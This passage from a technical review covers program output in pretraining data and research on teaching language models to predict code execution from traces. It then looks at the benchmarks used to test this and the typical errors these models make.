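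Almost everything in this estimate is templated text. Rule-bound output is much rarer and tends to appear in documentation and question-and-answer forums, which together make up 1.4% of the sample. If a tenth of their tokens were program output, it would make up 0.14% of the corpus. Ten trillion tokens with the same mixture would then include 14 billion tokens of program output, about as many as StarCoder2's structured notebooks contain in total, but most of it would be the short examples and confusing errors that people choose to post.

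### Text written by other models

The estimate leaves out model-generated text, which format shares can't measure. WebOrganizer, built by Wettig and colleagues, classifies a tutorial written by a chatbot as a tutorial. Corpora contained software-written prose before chatbots were common. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found machine-translated patents in C4. Translation software produced the English wording of these patents from claims an inventor had decided on.

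Measuring the share of model-written pages today requires a detector, and its errors can badly distort the result. If 10% of pages are model-written, a detector that catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of human-written pages will flag 12.5% of all pages, and more than a third of those will be human-written. If only 1% of pages were model-written, the same detector would flag about 5.8% of all pages, and about 86% of those would be human-written.

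Filtering may also change the share of model-generated text. The DCLM filter looks for text that resembles a reference collection, and Wettig and colleagues note that this collection consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Such a filter would plausibly favour pages written by chatbots over equally informative pages written by people. Some builders also add model-generated text on purpose. One of the corpora that Idahl and colleagues annotated consists entirely of synthetic instructions and conversations. Researchers can count text of this kind from the records of the project that made it.

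### What removal saves and what it may cost

Curators have good reasons to remove machine output. Much of it is repetitive, and a model trained on the same log a thousand times learns little after the first few. Much of the rest consists of values that come from outside the text, which a model can only memorise and will rarely need again. Training on these tokens takes as much computation as training on more useful ones. Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to records of code changes, usually including only the lines around a change to avoid spending computation on copying the rest of the file.

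The filters rely on surface features of a file, so they can remove useful training text along with useless text. For example, the rule against files with few letters removes both a program's printout of the Fibonacci numbers and a page of digits from a faulty sensor, although a reader can calculate each Fibonacci number after the first two from the two before it.

Filters based on a model's loss have a similar problem. One older method drops pages that a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts poorly. Idahl and colleagues point out that it penalises code and technical writing along with bad text. It can't distinguish random values from text that follows a rule the small model has not learned.

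Removing text posted by bots may also make the remaining data less representative. A testing service that reports after every change records successes as well as failures, so its logs could offset people's tendency to post failures more than successes. But a bot's log often depends on settings and files that aren't in the text. Keeping a small, varied sample of these logs might work better than keeping all or none, but this would need testing.

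The usual tests of data quality are badly suited to measuring what structured data teaches a model. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of formats that would most improve scores on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The best mixture for both together reduced the share of Structured Data from 2.1% to 1.4%. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can predict what a program will print, so this result is weak evidence about whether structured data teaches dynamics. The best mixtures for the individual benchmarks also differed considerably, which suggests that "quality" depends heavily on the test.

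Some weak evidence points the other way. Freeburg cites a finding that the choice of text-extraction software can shift scores by up to ten percentage points on WikiTQ, a benchmark of questions about tables. The largest StarCoder2 model, with 15 billion parameters, also beat the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder on tests of reasoning about code execution, although DeepSeekCoder was better at completing code in common languages. The notebook outputs and compiler pairs in StarCoder2's training data could explain that pattern, but so could many other differences between the two models, and DeepSeekCoder's developers have not disclosed its training data.

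Curators can also discard scraped rule-bound output and make a cleaner version by running programs themselves. The compiler pairs and the Kaggle table summaries are modest examples, and other projects record whole execution traces. Output made this way can show the inputs and the relevant state, and its producers can include as many ordinary successes as they like. Templated records of one-time events, such as a server's log from the night it failed, are harder to replace because the events can't be rerun.

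## Learning to run programs from outputs and execution traces

Researchers were running programs to make training data for neural networks well before today's language models. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network, which has a fixed-size memory, to read a short program character by character and then write the program's output. They used only programs that can be evaluated in one left-to-right pass with constant memory. Even so, the order of easy and hard programs during training mattered a great deal. With their best ordering, the network added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

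Their network had to answer straight after reading the program, which works badly for loops. A loop that runs 100 times usually needs about 100 steps of work, but a network does a fixed amount of computation per token. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to write down the lines a program visits and the values it computes before giving the result. They called this working space a scratchpad. As Beck, Gehring and colleagues summarise in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), models that wrote out the steps did better than models that predicted the output directly.

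Execution traces can make a program easier to learn, as `print(sum(range(10)))` shows. To print 45 at once, a network has to do all the additions, or use a shortcut, within the computation it has for a token or two. If it first writes the running totals 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, each one takes a single small addition, and the network can read the totals back, so they serve as memory. Training on the trace also provides a target at every step, so if the network predicts 11 after 6, training corrects that specific addition.

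### Testing output prediction

Most recent work measures this ability with CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions with example inputs and outputs that Alex Gu and colleagues released in 2024. One half of the test, CRUXEval-O, gives the function and an input and asks for the return value. The following invented item is in that form:

```
def f(table, cut):
    out = {}
    for a, b in table.items():
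        if a < cut:
            out[a] = b
    return out

assert f({5: 1, 7: 9, 8: 2}, 8) == ??
```

The function takes a dictionary of three entries and keeps those whose key is less than 8. Keys 5 and 7 pass and key 8 does not, so the answer is `{5: 1, 7: 9}`. A model that read `<` as "at most" would return all three entries. One that compared the values instead of the keys would keep the first and last, because the values are 1, 9 and 2. The name `f` doesn't indicate what the function does.

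The other half, CRUXEval-I, gives the output and asks for an input that produces it. Several inputs can be right (here `f({5: 1, 7: 9}, 8)` gives the same result), so a grader has to run the function on the model's proposed input. Scores are usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

### The Code World Model

The largest published attempt to teach execution is Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released with its weights in September 2025. In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) argue that a model learning to program has to know what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like, and that developers usually leave teaching this until late in training.

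Each trace records the local variables at each line of a Python program as it runs. The four-line function below multiplies and adds in a loop. Real traces separate their parts with special marker tokens, but this example uses columns instead.

```
def f(a, b):
    for i in range(b):
        a += a * i
    return a

f(1, 3)

     event    variables before the line            line
 1   call     {"a": "1", "b": "3"}                 def f(a, b):
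 2   line     {"a": "..", "b": ".."}               for i in range(b):
 3   line     {"a": "..", "b": "..", "i": "0"}     a += a * i
 4   line     {"a": "..", "b": "..", "i": ".."}    for i in range(b):
 5   line     {"a": "..", "b": "..", "i": "1"}     a += a * i
 6   line     {"a": "2", "b": "..", "i": ".."}     for i in range(b):
 7   line     {"a": "..", "b": "..", "i": "2"}     a += a * i
 8   line     {"a": "6", "b": "..", "i": ".."}     for i in range(b):
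 9   line     {"a": "..", "b": "..", "i": ".."}    return a
10   return   "6"                                  return a
```

Each row gives the variables just before the line ran, so the effect of a line appears in the next row. Two dots mean a value has not changed. In row 3, `i` is 0 and the function is about to add 1 × 0 to `a`, so row 4 marks `a` as unchanged. The second pass adds 1 × 1, which makes `a` 2, and the third adds 2 × 2, which makes it 6. By row 8 the loop has gone through its three numbers, so the next line to run is `return a`.

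To predict this text, the model has to copy, apply the rules of Python and do arithmetic. It can copy each line from the source code, but it has to follow the `for` loop to choose the right one. To predict the 6 in row 8, it has to find the current value of `a`, last printed in row 6, and combine it with the `i` in row 7. In a longer program, the value it needs may be hundreds of tokens back.

Copet and colleagues call the executed line the action and the variables the observation, but nobody chooses which line runs next. The program and its current values determine that. Given the source code and the input, the whole trace is environment text, and for an ordinary deterministic function the lowest possible loss on it is zero. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, so a function that deletes a file can have the same trace as one that does nothing.

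### Data and training stages

The main dataset contains traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The inputs came from a language model and a fuzzer, a tool that generates varied inputs automatically, so the data doesn't depend on which examples and puzzling errors people choose to post. The team also had a language model write 262,000 solutions to programming-contest problems, balanced between correct and incorrect ones. Incorrect solutions are as useful as correct ones here because their traces still accurately record what Python does. After the team removed very long traces, 70,000 traces from 33,000 programs remained.

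For larger software, the researchers built over 35,000 container images, which are sealed copies of a project together with everything needed to run it, and traced the test suites of more than 21,000 of them. They also gave tasks to language-model agents inside these containers, where the agents could create, edit and look through files and run shell commands. This produced 3 million trajectories, or records of commands and replies. In 45% of them, the agent had to repair a working function that the researchers had deliberately broken, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a `return` statement. The rest used real bugs from the projects' histories.

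Copet and colleagues kept the failed attempts because they wanted the model to learn how the environment behaves. The share of failures therefore depends on the tasks and the agents, not on what people choose to post. The model learned to predict both the agents' commands and the environment's responses, but the team left half of the responses out of the loss because they were so repetitive.

| Stage | Tokens | Longest sequence | Main contents |
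|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion | 8,000 tokens | Mostly English text, with about 30% code |
| Mid-training | 5 trillion | 131,000 tokens | 30% data made for world modelling, 40% other code, 30% from the pretraining mixture |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 billion | 32,000 tokens | Instructions, worked reasoning and some earlier data |
| Reinforcement learning | 172 billion | 131,000 tokens | Contest problems, software repair and mathematics |

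The 30% share in mid-training is 1.5 trillion tokens, about a hundred times the size of the notebook data in StarCoder2's corpus. The total includes repeated passes over the same data, and it includes source code and agents' commands as well as program output.

### What the traces added

To measure the effect of each kind of data, the team trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters. Each model had the same 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 1 trillion tokens of mid-training on a different mixture of data. The last column of the table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real projects. Each fix must pass tests that the model cannot see.

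| Data added in mid-training | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Records of GitHub code changes | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent trajectories | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by about 6, although the traces only go from input to output. Copet and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two may be noise, but the 29-point gain is not. They added the datasets one after another and never tested traces or agent trajectories alone.

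The full-size model got 87.7% of the CRUXEval outputs right when it wrote the whole trace, but 58.1% when it went straight from the call to the return value in the same format. It had mainly learned from the traces to take one step at a time, and it could not reliably do all the steps at once.

Ordinary reasoning in prose did better still, at 94.3%, but averaged 1,164 tokens per answer, compared with 497 for a trace. Before reinforcement learning, traces scored higher, at 87.3% compared with 83.3% for prose. This last stage of training rewarded correct solutions to coding and mathematics problems, and its prompts asked for reasoning in prose, so it is not surprising that prose gained most.

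### Traces rewritten as prose

Other researchers at Meta have tried to get the benefits of both formats. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) gave recorded traces to Qwen3-32B and asked it to explain each run in plain English. For the function above, the model might write that `a` starts at 1, that the three passes add 0, 1 and 4, and that the function returns 6. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to state specific values, to follow the trace even where it looked wrong, and never to mention the trace. They also warned it that a function's name might not match what its code does.

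The rewriting turns machine text into something closer to author text. The interpreter still determines the values, but a model determines the wording and which steps to skip. Maimon and colleagues then used the explanations as answers to a user's request, so the learner was trained to produce them as its own responses. Part of its training therefore goes toward matching Qwen's phrasing, which a strict trace would not require.

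To catch errors, they discarded every explanation whose final output differed from the recorded one. This check misses mistakes in the intermediate steps. In one of the samples they print, the explanation describes a value as growing by 1 at each step when it stays at 1, but the final answer is still correct.

About 80 million explanations remained. With them in the fine-tuning data, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CRUXEval-O rose from 48.5% to 75.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 37.5% to 68.0%. These gains are as large as those from raw traces in Meta's earlier experiment, and they came from fine-tuning models that another company had pretrained.

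Contest solutions are longer and harder than CRUXEval functions, and imitation worked poorly on them. After Maimon and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on the prose explanations, it predicted only 30.3% of outputs correctly on one set of contest programs. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on outputs alone. The model could write out whatever intermediate steps it liked, and received +1 if its predicted output matched the real one and −1 otherwise. Accuracy rose to 89.6%.

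The prose explanations still helped after this stage. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% with them and 75.7% without them, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% with them and 57.1% without them. Smaller models apparently gain more from seeing the steps written out.

### Conditioning on a debugger command

Programmers rarely step through every line of a program. Instead, they use a debugger to stop it at a chosen line and look at the variables there. Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate the debugger. Given the source code, the current state and a command, the model predicts the state the debugger would show next.

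The commands include stepping into a function, stepping over it, running to its return, and running to a breakpoint, a line the programmer has marked. In the earlier example, running to a breakpoint at `return a` just after the call should show `a` as 6 without the seven rows in between. These commands are choices that the program does not determine, unlike the "actions" in Meta's original traces.

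Beck and colleagues generated the debugger commands at random, with a chosen probability for each kind. They wanted the model to learn what each command does, and they expect a coding agent to decide later which ones to use. Ha and Schmidhuber steered their racing car at random for a similar reason. Beck and colleagues applied the random commands to recorded runs from the Code World Model's data, which produced about 115 billion tokens of debugger sessions.

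The team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. It predicted the next state exactly more than 90% of the time across the main forward commands. On CRUXEval-O, it got the output right 83.2% of the time when it jumped to a breakpoint at the return line, and 77.9% with the plain "run to the return" command, which does not give it that line. The original model had scored 58.1% on the same kind of jump, so the ability to skip steps can be trained too. Accuracy still fell as the jump skipped more of the program.

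They also trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch. One, trained on 150 billion tokens of debugger sessions and no ordinary text, scored 57.7% with the breakpoint command. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 7 trillion tokens without traces, had scored 45.4%. The comparison is rough, since the prompts differ and the breakpoint gives away the return line, but it suggests that general text is inefficient for this purpose.

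Beck and colleagues also used the same data in reverse, training the models to predict the state before the current one or the arguments that led to it. The lowest possible loss on this task is above zero because many inputs can lead to the same state. For example, a sorted list could have started in any order. When the researchers accepted any input that gave the right output, the large model scored 66.5% and the small one 53.6%.

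### Perfect execution in a small language

These three projects share a tracing method and come largely from one company. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more independent evidence in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. They designed a much smaller language, MicroPy, which has procedure calls, conditions, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, but a programmer can build addition from operations on single bits. Given enough memory, it can express any computation.

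Each step of a MicroPy run either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. For example, a step may replace a conditional whose test is true with its first branch. Since there are only a few kinds of step, a model that learns all of them reliably could run any program that fits in its context. To keep programs within that limit, a procedure outside the model deletes the intermediate steps of each finished sub-calculation and keeps only the result. The context then grows with the memory a program needs rather than its running time.

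Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters on randomly generated programs. Some came from a generator designed to produce combinations of steps that are rare under ordinary random sampling. No training program had a trace longer than 128 lines.

The researchers wrote the test programs themselves, covering six tasks: copying and flipping bits, adding and multiplying binary numbers, and checking and solving small logic puzzles. The longest run took 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit. They report that the model got 100% of the tokens right across 252 programs and about 225,000 steps.

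This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn the rules of a language from traces of meaningless programs and apply them to programs with a purpose, but the result is narrow. The binary numbers had at most 10 bits, the researchers trained one model from one random starting point, and no step required more than 4,096 tokens of context. A single line of real Python can sort a list or search a long string, whereas MicroPy breaks everything into tiny pieces. The outside procedure also did some of the bookkeeping.

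These results and Meta's are very strong evidence that models can learn to execute short programs from purpose-built traces. The gains are large, they appear at several model sizes, and the models had not seen the test programs. For long programs in ordinary languages, the best results also required reinforcement learning, and none of these tests involves running a whole software project.

### Output without the program

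In all of this work, the model sees the source code. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a learner only on program outputs. They used a universal machine, which can run any computation given enough time and memory, and wrote its programs in a language with eight basic instructions. Each program produced a string of bytes, which the learner was trained to predict by ordinary next-token prediction. Because it never saw the program, it had to find the pattern in the output itself.

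The simplest version samples programs at random from a fixed distribution. In the main version, a second model proposes programs and learns which ones are useful. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding this model for output on which the learner had a high loss, but a program can raise the loss by printing random bytes, which, like commit hashes, contain nothing to learn. They instead rewarded programs when training on their output would move the learner's weights in the direction they had recently been moving.

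Neither model trained on natural data, but the learner's loss on natural text, computer code, images, speech and melodies fell steadily as the two models used more computation. The loss fell much more slowly when the learner trained on output from the fixed random programs. Output from random grammars, a more structured kind of artificial data, helped strongly with language-like material but less consistently with other kinds of data.

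Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the learner picks up general regularities found in many kinds of data, such as copying and recursion. It cannot have learned specific facts, such as that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. The experiment did depend on some natural data, because they used the loss on web text and DNA to choose training settings. The learner also never had to run a program, and a lower loss on natural text doesn't show that it could. The result is better evidence that program output can teach habits of prediction that are useful on other data.

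### What ordinary pretraining already teaches

Models trained without special traces could still predict some outputs. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.4% on CRUXEval-O without them. Random guessing would score close to zero, since the answer is an exact string, list or other value. Maimon and colleagues' comparison models, fine-tuned on mathematics and coding but not on trace explanations, scored 37.5% and 48.5%. Copet and colleagues tested other companies' models of roughly 30 billion parameters with reasoning mode off, and scores ranged from 60.0% for Gemma-3-27B to 72.5% for Qwen3-32B.

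Ordinary training probably teaches a fair amount about what short programs do, but these scores are little evidence of which text teaches it. Pretraining mixtures contain code, tutorials that explain code, and interpreter sessions that show its results, and none of these comparisons removes one and keeps the others. The companies may also have trained on execution data they haven't described, which makes the higher scores especially hard to interpret.

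A model can sometimes give the correct answer without running the function step by step. Programmers often filter a dictionary by its keys, and a model that recognises this pattern in the example above can write down the two remaining entries. Recognising the pattern is still knowledge of what the code does, but it may not carry over to a familiar-looking function with one unusual line.

A direct test would train two models on the same corpus, but for one of them replace the output in interpreter sessions and notebooks with the same amount of other text. Until someone runs this test at a useful scale, the evidence that such output in ordinary corpora teaches models to execute programs is suggestive at best.

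### Does learning execution improve code writing?

The direct evidence mostly suggests that learning to predict outputs does not make models better at writing or repairing code. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter models, traces added 29 points to output prediction, but the repair rate on SWE-bench Verified was 18.4%, compared with 18.6% before. Maimon and colleagues got a similar result by fine-tuning on prose explanations. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on CRUXEval-O, but its scores on three tests of writing code hardly changed, going from 63.4% to 63.2%, from 65.2% to 65.9%, and from 41.4% to 41.3%. The smaller model's scores changed just as little.

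Agent trajectories did raise the repair rate, from 18.4% to 22.1%. But they contain the agents' commands as well as the resulting output, and they resemble the test far more closely than line-by-line traces do. The model may have improved by copying how an agent looks for a bug, by learning what the tools return, or both.

Maimon and colleagues had more success by using a model's output predictions to choose among its solutions. Contest problems usually include a few example tests with expected answers, but models often don't use them. On one problem set, Qwen3-32B's first attempts passed all the examples only 56.3% of the time. The researchers had a model write 20 solutions, predict what each would print on the examples, and submit the one whose predictions matched the most expected answers. This raised the share of correct solutions by several percentage points without running any code.

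In a second method, the model predicts the output of its own solution, compares it with the expected output, and either submits the solution or revises it. One task was to decide whether a person could produce a certain string by typing another and sometimes pressing backspace. The model's program did not allow for pressing backspace when nothing had been typed. The model predicted that its program would output "NO" where the example expected "YES", then found and fixed the mistake.

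| Method, with the Code World Model | First problem set | Second problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on contest problems only | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Revising with predicted output | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Revising with real output | 65.3% | 63.8% |

The gains over the first row are 2.4 and 1.3 points, and the revising model used an average of just over three attempts per problem. The models needed training before the method worked. When the researchers put the original Code World Model into the same loop, its score fell by 4.8 points on one set and 7.4 on the other, and Qwen3-32B's fell by 10.6 and 20.1. Those models often predicted the output wrongly and then ignored the feedback.

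There is therefore modest evidence that execution prediction helps a model check code, and little evidence that it improves the first draft. Real execution gave better results than simulated execution on both problem sets, so predicting the output makes most sense when running the code is slow or impossible. Maimon and colleagues mention machine-learning tasks that take up to nine hours to run, but their experiments cover only single-file contest programs.

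## Where predicted execution goes wrong

Running code gave better results than simulating it because the simulations contain mistakes, and those mistakes follow patterns. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) looked for these patterns in Meta's Code World Model, which learned to write out execution traces line by line. The model predicted 85.0% of the 800 CRUXEval-O outputs correctly, slightly below the 87.7% that Meta's team had measured. Rahmani also converted HumanEval, a set of Python problems normally used to test code writing, into an output-prediction test like CRUXEval-O, and the model scored 91.4% on 723 items.

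On CRUXEval-O, strings (pieces of text such as `'abc'`) made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. The failure rate was about 22% for strings and 7% for everything else. On HumanEval, strings made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers, but there were only 32 wrong answers, so the 44% could easily be off by fifteen percentage points.

Many of the mistakes are small. One function strips certain characters from the end of a string and should return `'XQuery 2.'`, but the model predicted `'XQuery 2.2'`. Another reverses a string of digits, and the model left out a digit.

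### Nested string functions

Rahmani then ran a more controlled test. He took 25 short string functions and kept the 15 that the model got right in at least nine of ten trials. He nested these functions, so that each one took the previous one's output as its input, and tested 100 random combinations at each nesting depth.

| Nested calls | Correct | Expected if each call were right 95.3% of the time | Accuracy per call that would explain the result |
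|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% | 87% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% | 83% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% | 79% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% | 76% |

The 95.3% is the average for the 15 functions on their own. It is probably too high, because a function the model gets right only 80% of the time would still pass a ten-trial screen more than a third of the time. But the last column also falls with depth, so each call seems to get harder as the nesting gets deeper. The strings may explain this. One function puts a separator between all the letters, which turns `qgjucy` into `q-g-j-u-c-y`. If the next function capitalises every second character, it changes nothing, because every second character is a hyphen, and a model that expects alternating capitals will get this wrong.

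Seven other data types, including numbers, lists and dictionaries, stayed at 100% with five nested calls, but Rahmani tested each type only ten times. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would get ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Together, the 70 correct answers do rule out an accuracy near the 25% for strings. But strings may not be the cause of the low score, because the other functions were much easier. One of the functions for true-or-false values returns its input unchanged, while some of the string functions loop through every letter. A fairer test would apply the same operations, such as reversing or dropping the first item, to a string and to a list of its characters.

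### A separator that disappears

Rahmani's explanation is that the model reads tokens instead of characters. The software that divides text into tokens merges common sequences of characters, and the merges depend on what is next to them:

```
text        tokens
-.          -.
a-.-.b      a    -    .-    .    b
```

The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but in the longer string both of its occurrences are split across tokens. Python splits the string at each separator into `a`, an empty string and `b`. The model returned `a`, `-` and `b`. To split the string correctly, it would have to know how each token is spelled and put the spellings back together.

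His second example fits the tokenization explanation less well. Python finds no match for `" B "` in `" BaB "`, but the model reported one at position 1. The first token of the search pattern again doesn't occur in the longer text, so a model that simply looked for that token would have correctly found no match. Rahmani didn't test a model that reads individual characters, so tokenization is a plausible but unproven cause of the string errors.

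He also rewrote the programs the model had failed on, so the trace would show intermediate results or go through a string one character at a time. This raised the CRUXEval-O score from 85.0% to 90.4% and the nested-string scores by three to five points. Since he rewrote only the failures, the score could not fall, and a second attempt at the original programs might have recovered some of them anyway.

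Spelling out more steps also makes traces longer, and the model already ran out of tokens on 0.8% of CRUXEval-O and 4.1% of HumanEval. In one of these cases, a loop inserts items into a list while reading from a copy of it. Python finishes after a few passes, but the model may have read from the growing list instead, which would make the loop endless.

### Losing the place in a program

Rahmani's other main test, *permutation tracking*, measures how well a model keeps up with a long sequence of simple changes. A program gives a few variables their starting values and then repeatedly shuffles them. The task comes from Julien Siems and colleagues, apparently in work since published as *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026). Here is Rahmani's example with three variables:

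```
line                     a   b   c
a, b, c = 6, 6, 8        6   6   8
a, b, c = b, c, a        6   8   6
a, b, c = b, a, c        8   6   6
```

Python reads all the values on the right before it changes anything on the left, so in the last line `a` takes the old value of `b`, 8, and `b` takes the old value of `a`, 6. The full test uses five variables and between 8 and 128 shuffles, and a model passes only if it gets all five final values right.

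The Code World Model's accuracy fell sharply as the programs got longer. *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani's blog post about the paper, reports 0% accuracy at 64 or more shuffles. GPT-5's accuracy also fell quickly, but GPT-5 was prompted for only the final values, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

The errors usually began in the line of code rather than the values. In the example above, the model wrote the last line as `a, b, c = c, a, b`, then gave 6, 6 and 8, the values that line would produce. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step and had the model predict only the values, a method called teacher forcing, accuracy at 128 shuffles was 90%.

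It is unclear how impressive the 90% is. If the model had to build on its own earlier values, it must have updated them correctly about 99.9% of the time to get through 128 steps. But the blog post says the correct values were also supplied after each line. In that case, the model only had to predict one step ahead, and 90% would be a fairly poor score.

Rahmani calls the wrong lines "action hallucination", after the Code World Model's term for executed lines, "actions". But nobody chooses these lines, and this program has no branches or loops, so the model only has to copy the next line from its prompt. The errors are therefore in the model's dynamics, specifically in how it predicts the current position in the program, which is part of the machine's state. The traces print every variable after every step, but not the line number.

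A model could lose its place in a program with repeated lines. Five variables can be shuffled in 120 ways, so a program with 64 randomly chosen shuffles, one per line, will contain about 17 pairs of identical lines. A model that finds its place by looking for the line it has just executed may then continue from the wrong copy. Nobody appears to have tested this, but adding line numbers to the traces would be an easy way to check.

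Teacher forcing is easy when a program's lines always run in file order. In a program with an `if` statement, the next line depends on the variables, so whoever supplies it has to run the program or rely on the variable values the model predicted. Transformers also have theoretical limits on tracking state that the text does not restate.

### Longer runs with newer models

Newer models still make more mistakes on longer runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to contest problems. Each case has a shorter and a longer run of the same code. Models had to predict the output without executing code. For the longer run, they also had to predict the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ended.

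The best model setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, got 93.0% of the final outputs right on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. It got 65.5% of the variable values right inside the loop and 63.5% after it. Across all four tasks, the model scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning at its lowest setting.

Across all the models, switching to the longer run turned 528 correct Python answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. Chen and colleagues caution that longer inputs also change which branches a program takes and how long the answer is, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

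The model could predict the output better than the program's intermediate variables, partly because it had to get several variables right at once. Another reason may be that it can sometimes solve the contest problem in its own way, without following the program. For example, one program has to process 1,002 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A pattern this regular might allow a shortcut to the final count, but the values halfway through the loop depend on how the program works.

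One routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, was far harder than the contest programs. The best of the seven model settings answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other six answered none.

### Broken code, other compilers and running costs

Most tests of execution use working programs and require the model to predict only their result. *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents WoC, a broader benchmark of 1,160 problems in eight areas. *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025), apparently an earlier version of the same work, gives scores for each area. The models tested are now old, but the differences between areas are still informative.

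When it reasoned step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96 out of 100 on ordinary Python programs. On code with deliberately inserted bugs, it scored 62 for Python, 21 for Java and 17 for C++. It scored 18 on C++ snippets whose output depends on the compiler, language version or optimisation settings.

The Python scores count only exact matches, while the others measure how much the predicted text overlaps with the real text, so they can't be compared directly. An overlap of 17 or 18 is still low for compiler messages, which share a lot of standard wording. A model can easily produce a plausible C++ error, but the exact text depends on compiler details that are rarely in the source code.

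Programs also take time and use memory, which their output usually doesn't show. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, tested 12 models on 435 examples from SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model a project's code, including every function that a test would execute, and asked whether the test would pass, how long it would take and how much memory it would need. They also asked the models to rank the functions and lines that would use the most time and memory, which programmers normally find with a profiling tool.

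Most models predicted too many passes. GPT-5.5 caught 73.5% of the failing tests and was nearly always right when it predicted a failure, but Claude Opus 4.7 caught only 34.5% and the Code World Model 21%. We would expect the opposite bias if people mostly post failed runs. Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that models infer what code does from its names and comments. If so, a model will tend to predict that a test called `test_login` passes.

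The best predictions of time and memory were typically off by a factor of nearly four, and most models overestimated. Smaller models tended to output suspicious-looking numbers, and one often predicted 12,345 milliseconds. The Code World Model predicted zero milliseconds in 247 cases, and its output included the explanation that it could not calculate the time precisely. Its traces contain no timings, so it could not have learned from them how long a line takes.

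Some error in the timings is unavoidable, since the code doesn't show how fast the computer is. Errors in the profiler rankings are better evidence of a gap in the models' knowledge, because the slowest function on one computer will often be the slowest on another. The function that used the most time or memory appeared among a model's first five guesses less than 17% of the time. At best, about a third of the functions that a model listed had actually run. The prompt asked for an explanation of two to four sentences, so longer reasoning might improve these results.

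### Which errors spread

Some of these mistakes have little effect on later predictions. If a model predicts that a function takes 20 seconds when it takes five, it can still predict the function's result correctly. But if it loses track of which line is running or gets a counter wrong, any later predictions that depend on that will probably be wrong too.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measured how errors of this second kind spread through small Python services, such as a bank ledger and a rate limiter, which rejects users who make too many requests. Each of the 255 scenarios shows the service's code and some past requests and replies, then changes one part of the code or the stored data. The model has to predict the replies to the next 40 requests.

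In one scenario, a small edit makes the rate limiter reject any request with a weight of 1, including three of the 40 future requests. Three others get different replies only because the earlier rejections left the counters lower. A prediction that ignored the edit would get 34 of the 40 replies right but miss all six that changed. Over the whole benchmark, ignoring the change gets 75.7% of replies right, more than any of the four models Zhang tested.

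| Earlier replies that the model could see | Correct predictions of the replies that changed |
|---|---|
| The real replies | 54.3% to 61.7% |
| None after the change | 23.2% to 29.0% |
| Its own predictions | 24.8% to 33.2% |

When the models continued from their own predictions, they got all 40 replies right in at most 1.2% of scenarios, or about three out of 255. Zhang concludes that errors compound, but the table suggests that the models mainly lacked correct information about the service's current state. Their earlier mistakes do not seem to have been the main problem, because the models did no better when the prompt left out their earlier predictions. Without correct state information, a model has to work out the effect of all the earlier requests within a single answer, where mistakes can still build up.

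Current models simulate single steps well, at least when the text shows the whole state and the step doesn't involve awkward strings. Over a few steps, their predictions can be as good as running the program, but small errors add up quickly. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step will get through 128 steps without a mistake only 28% of the time. For anything the text doesn't show, such as memory use or a compiler's behaviour, a plausible answer is weak evidence that the model has simulated anything. In a long simulation, it helps to replace the predicted state with the real one as often as possible.

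## How state is tracked inside the network

A model that predicts a program's output correctly may or may not have kept track of the program's variables. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) mentions a transformer trained on routes through a city, which predicted the routes almost perfectly although its internal map made no spatial sense. To find out what information a network holds, researchers look at its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

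### Reading a variable, then changing it

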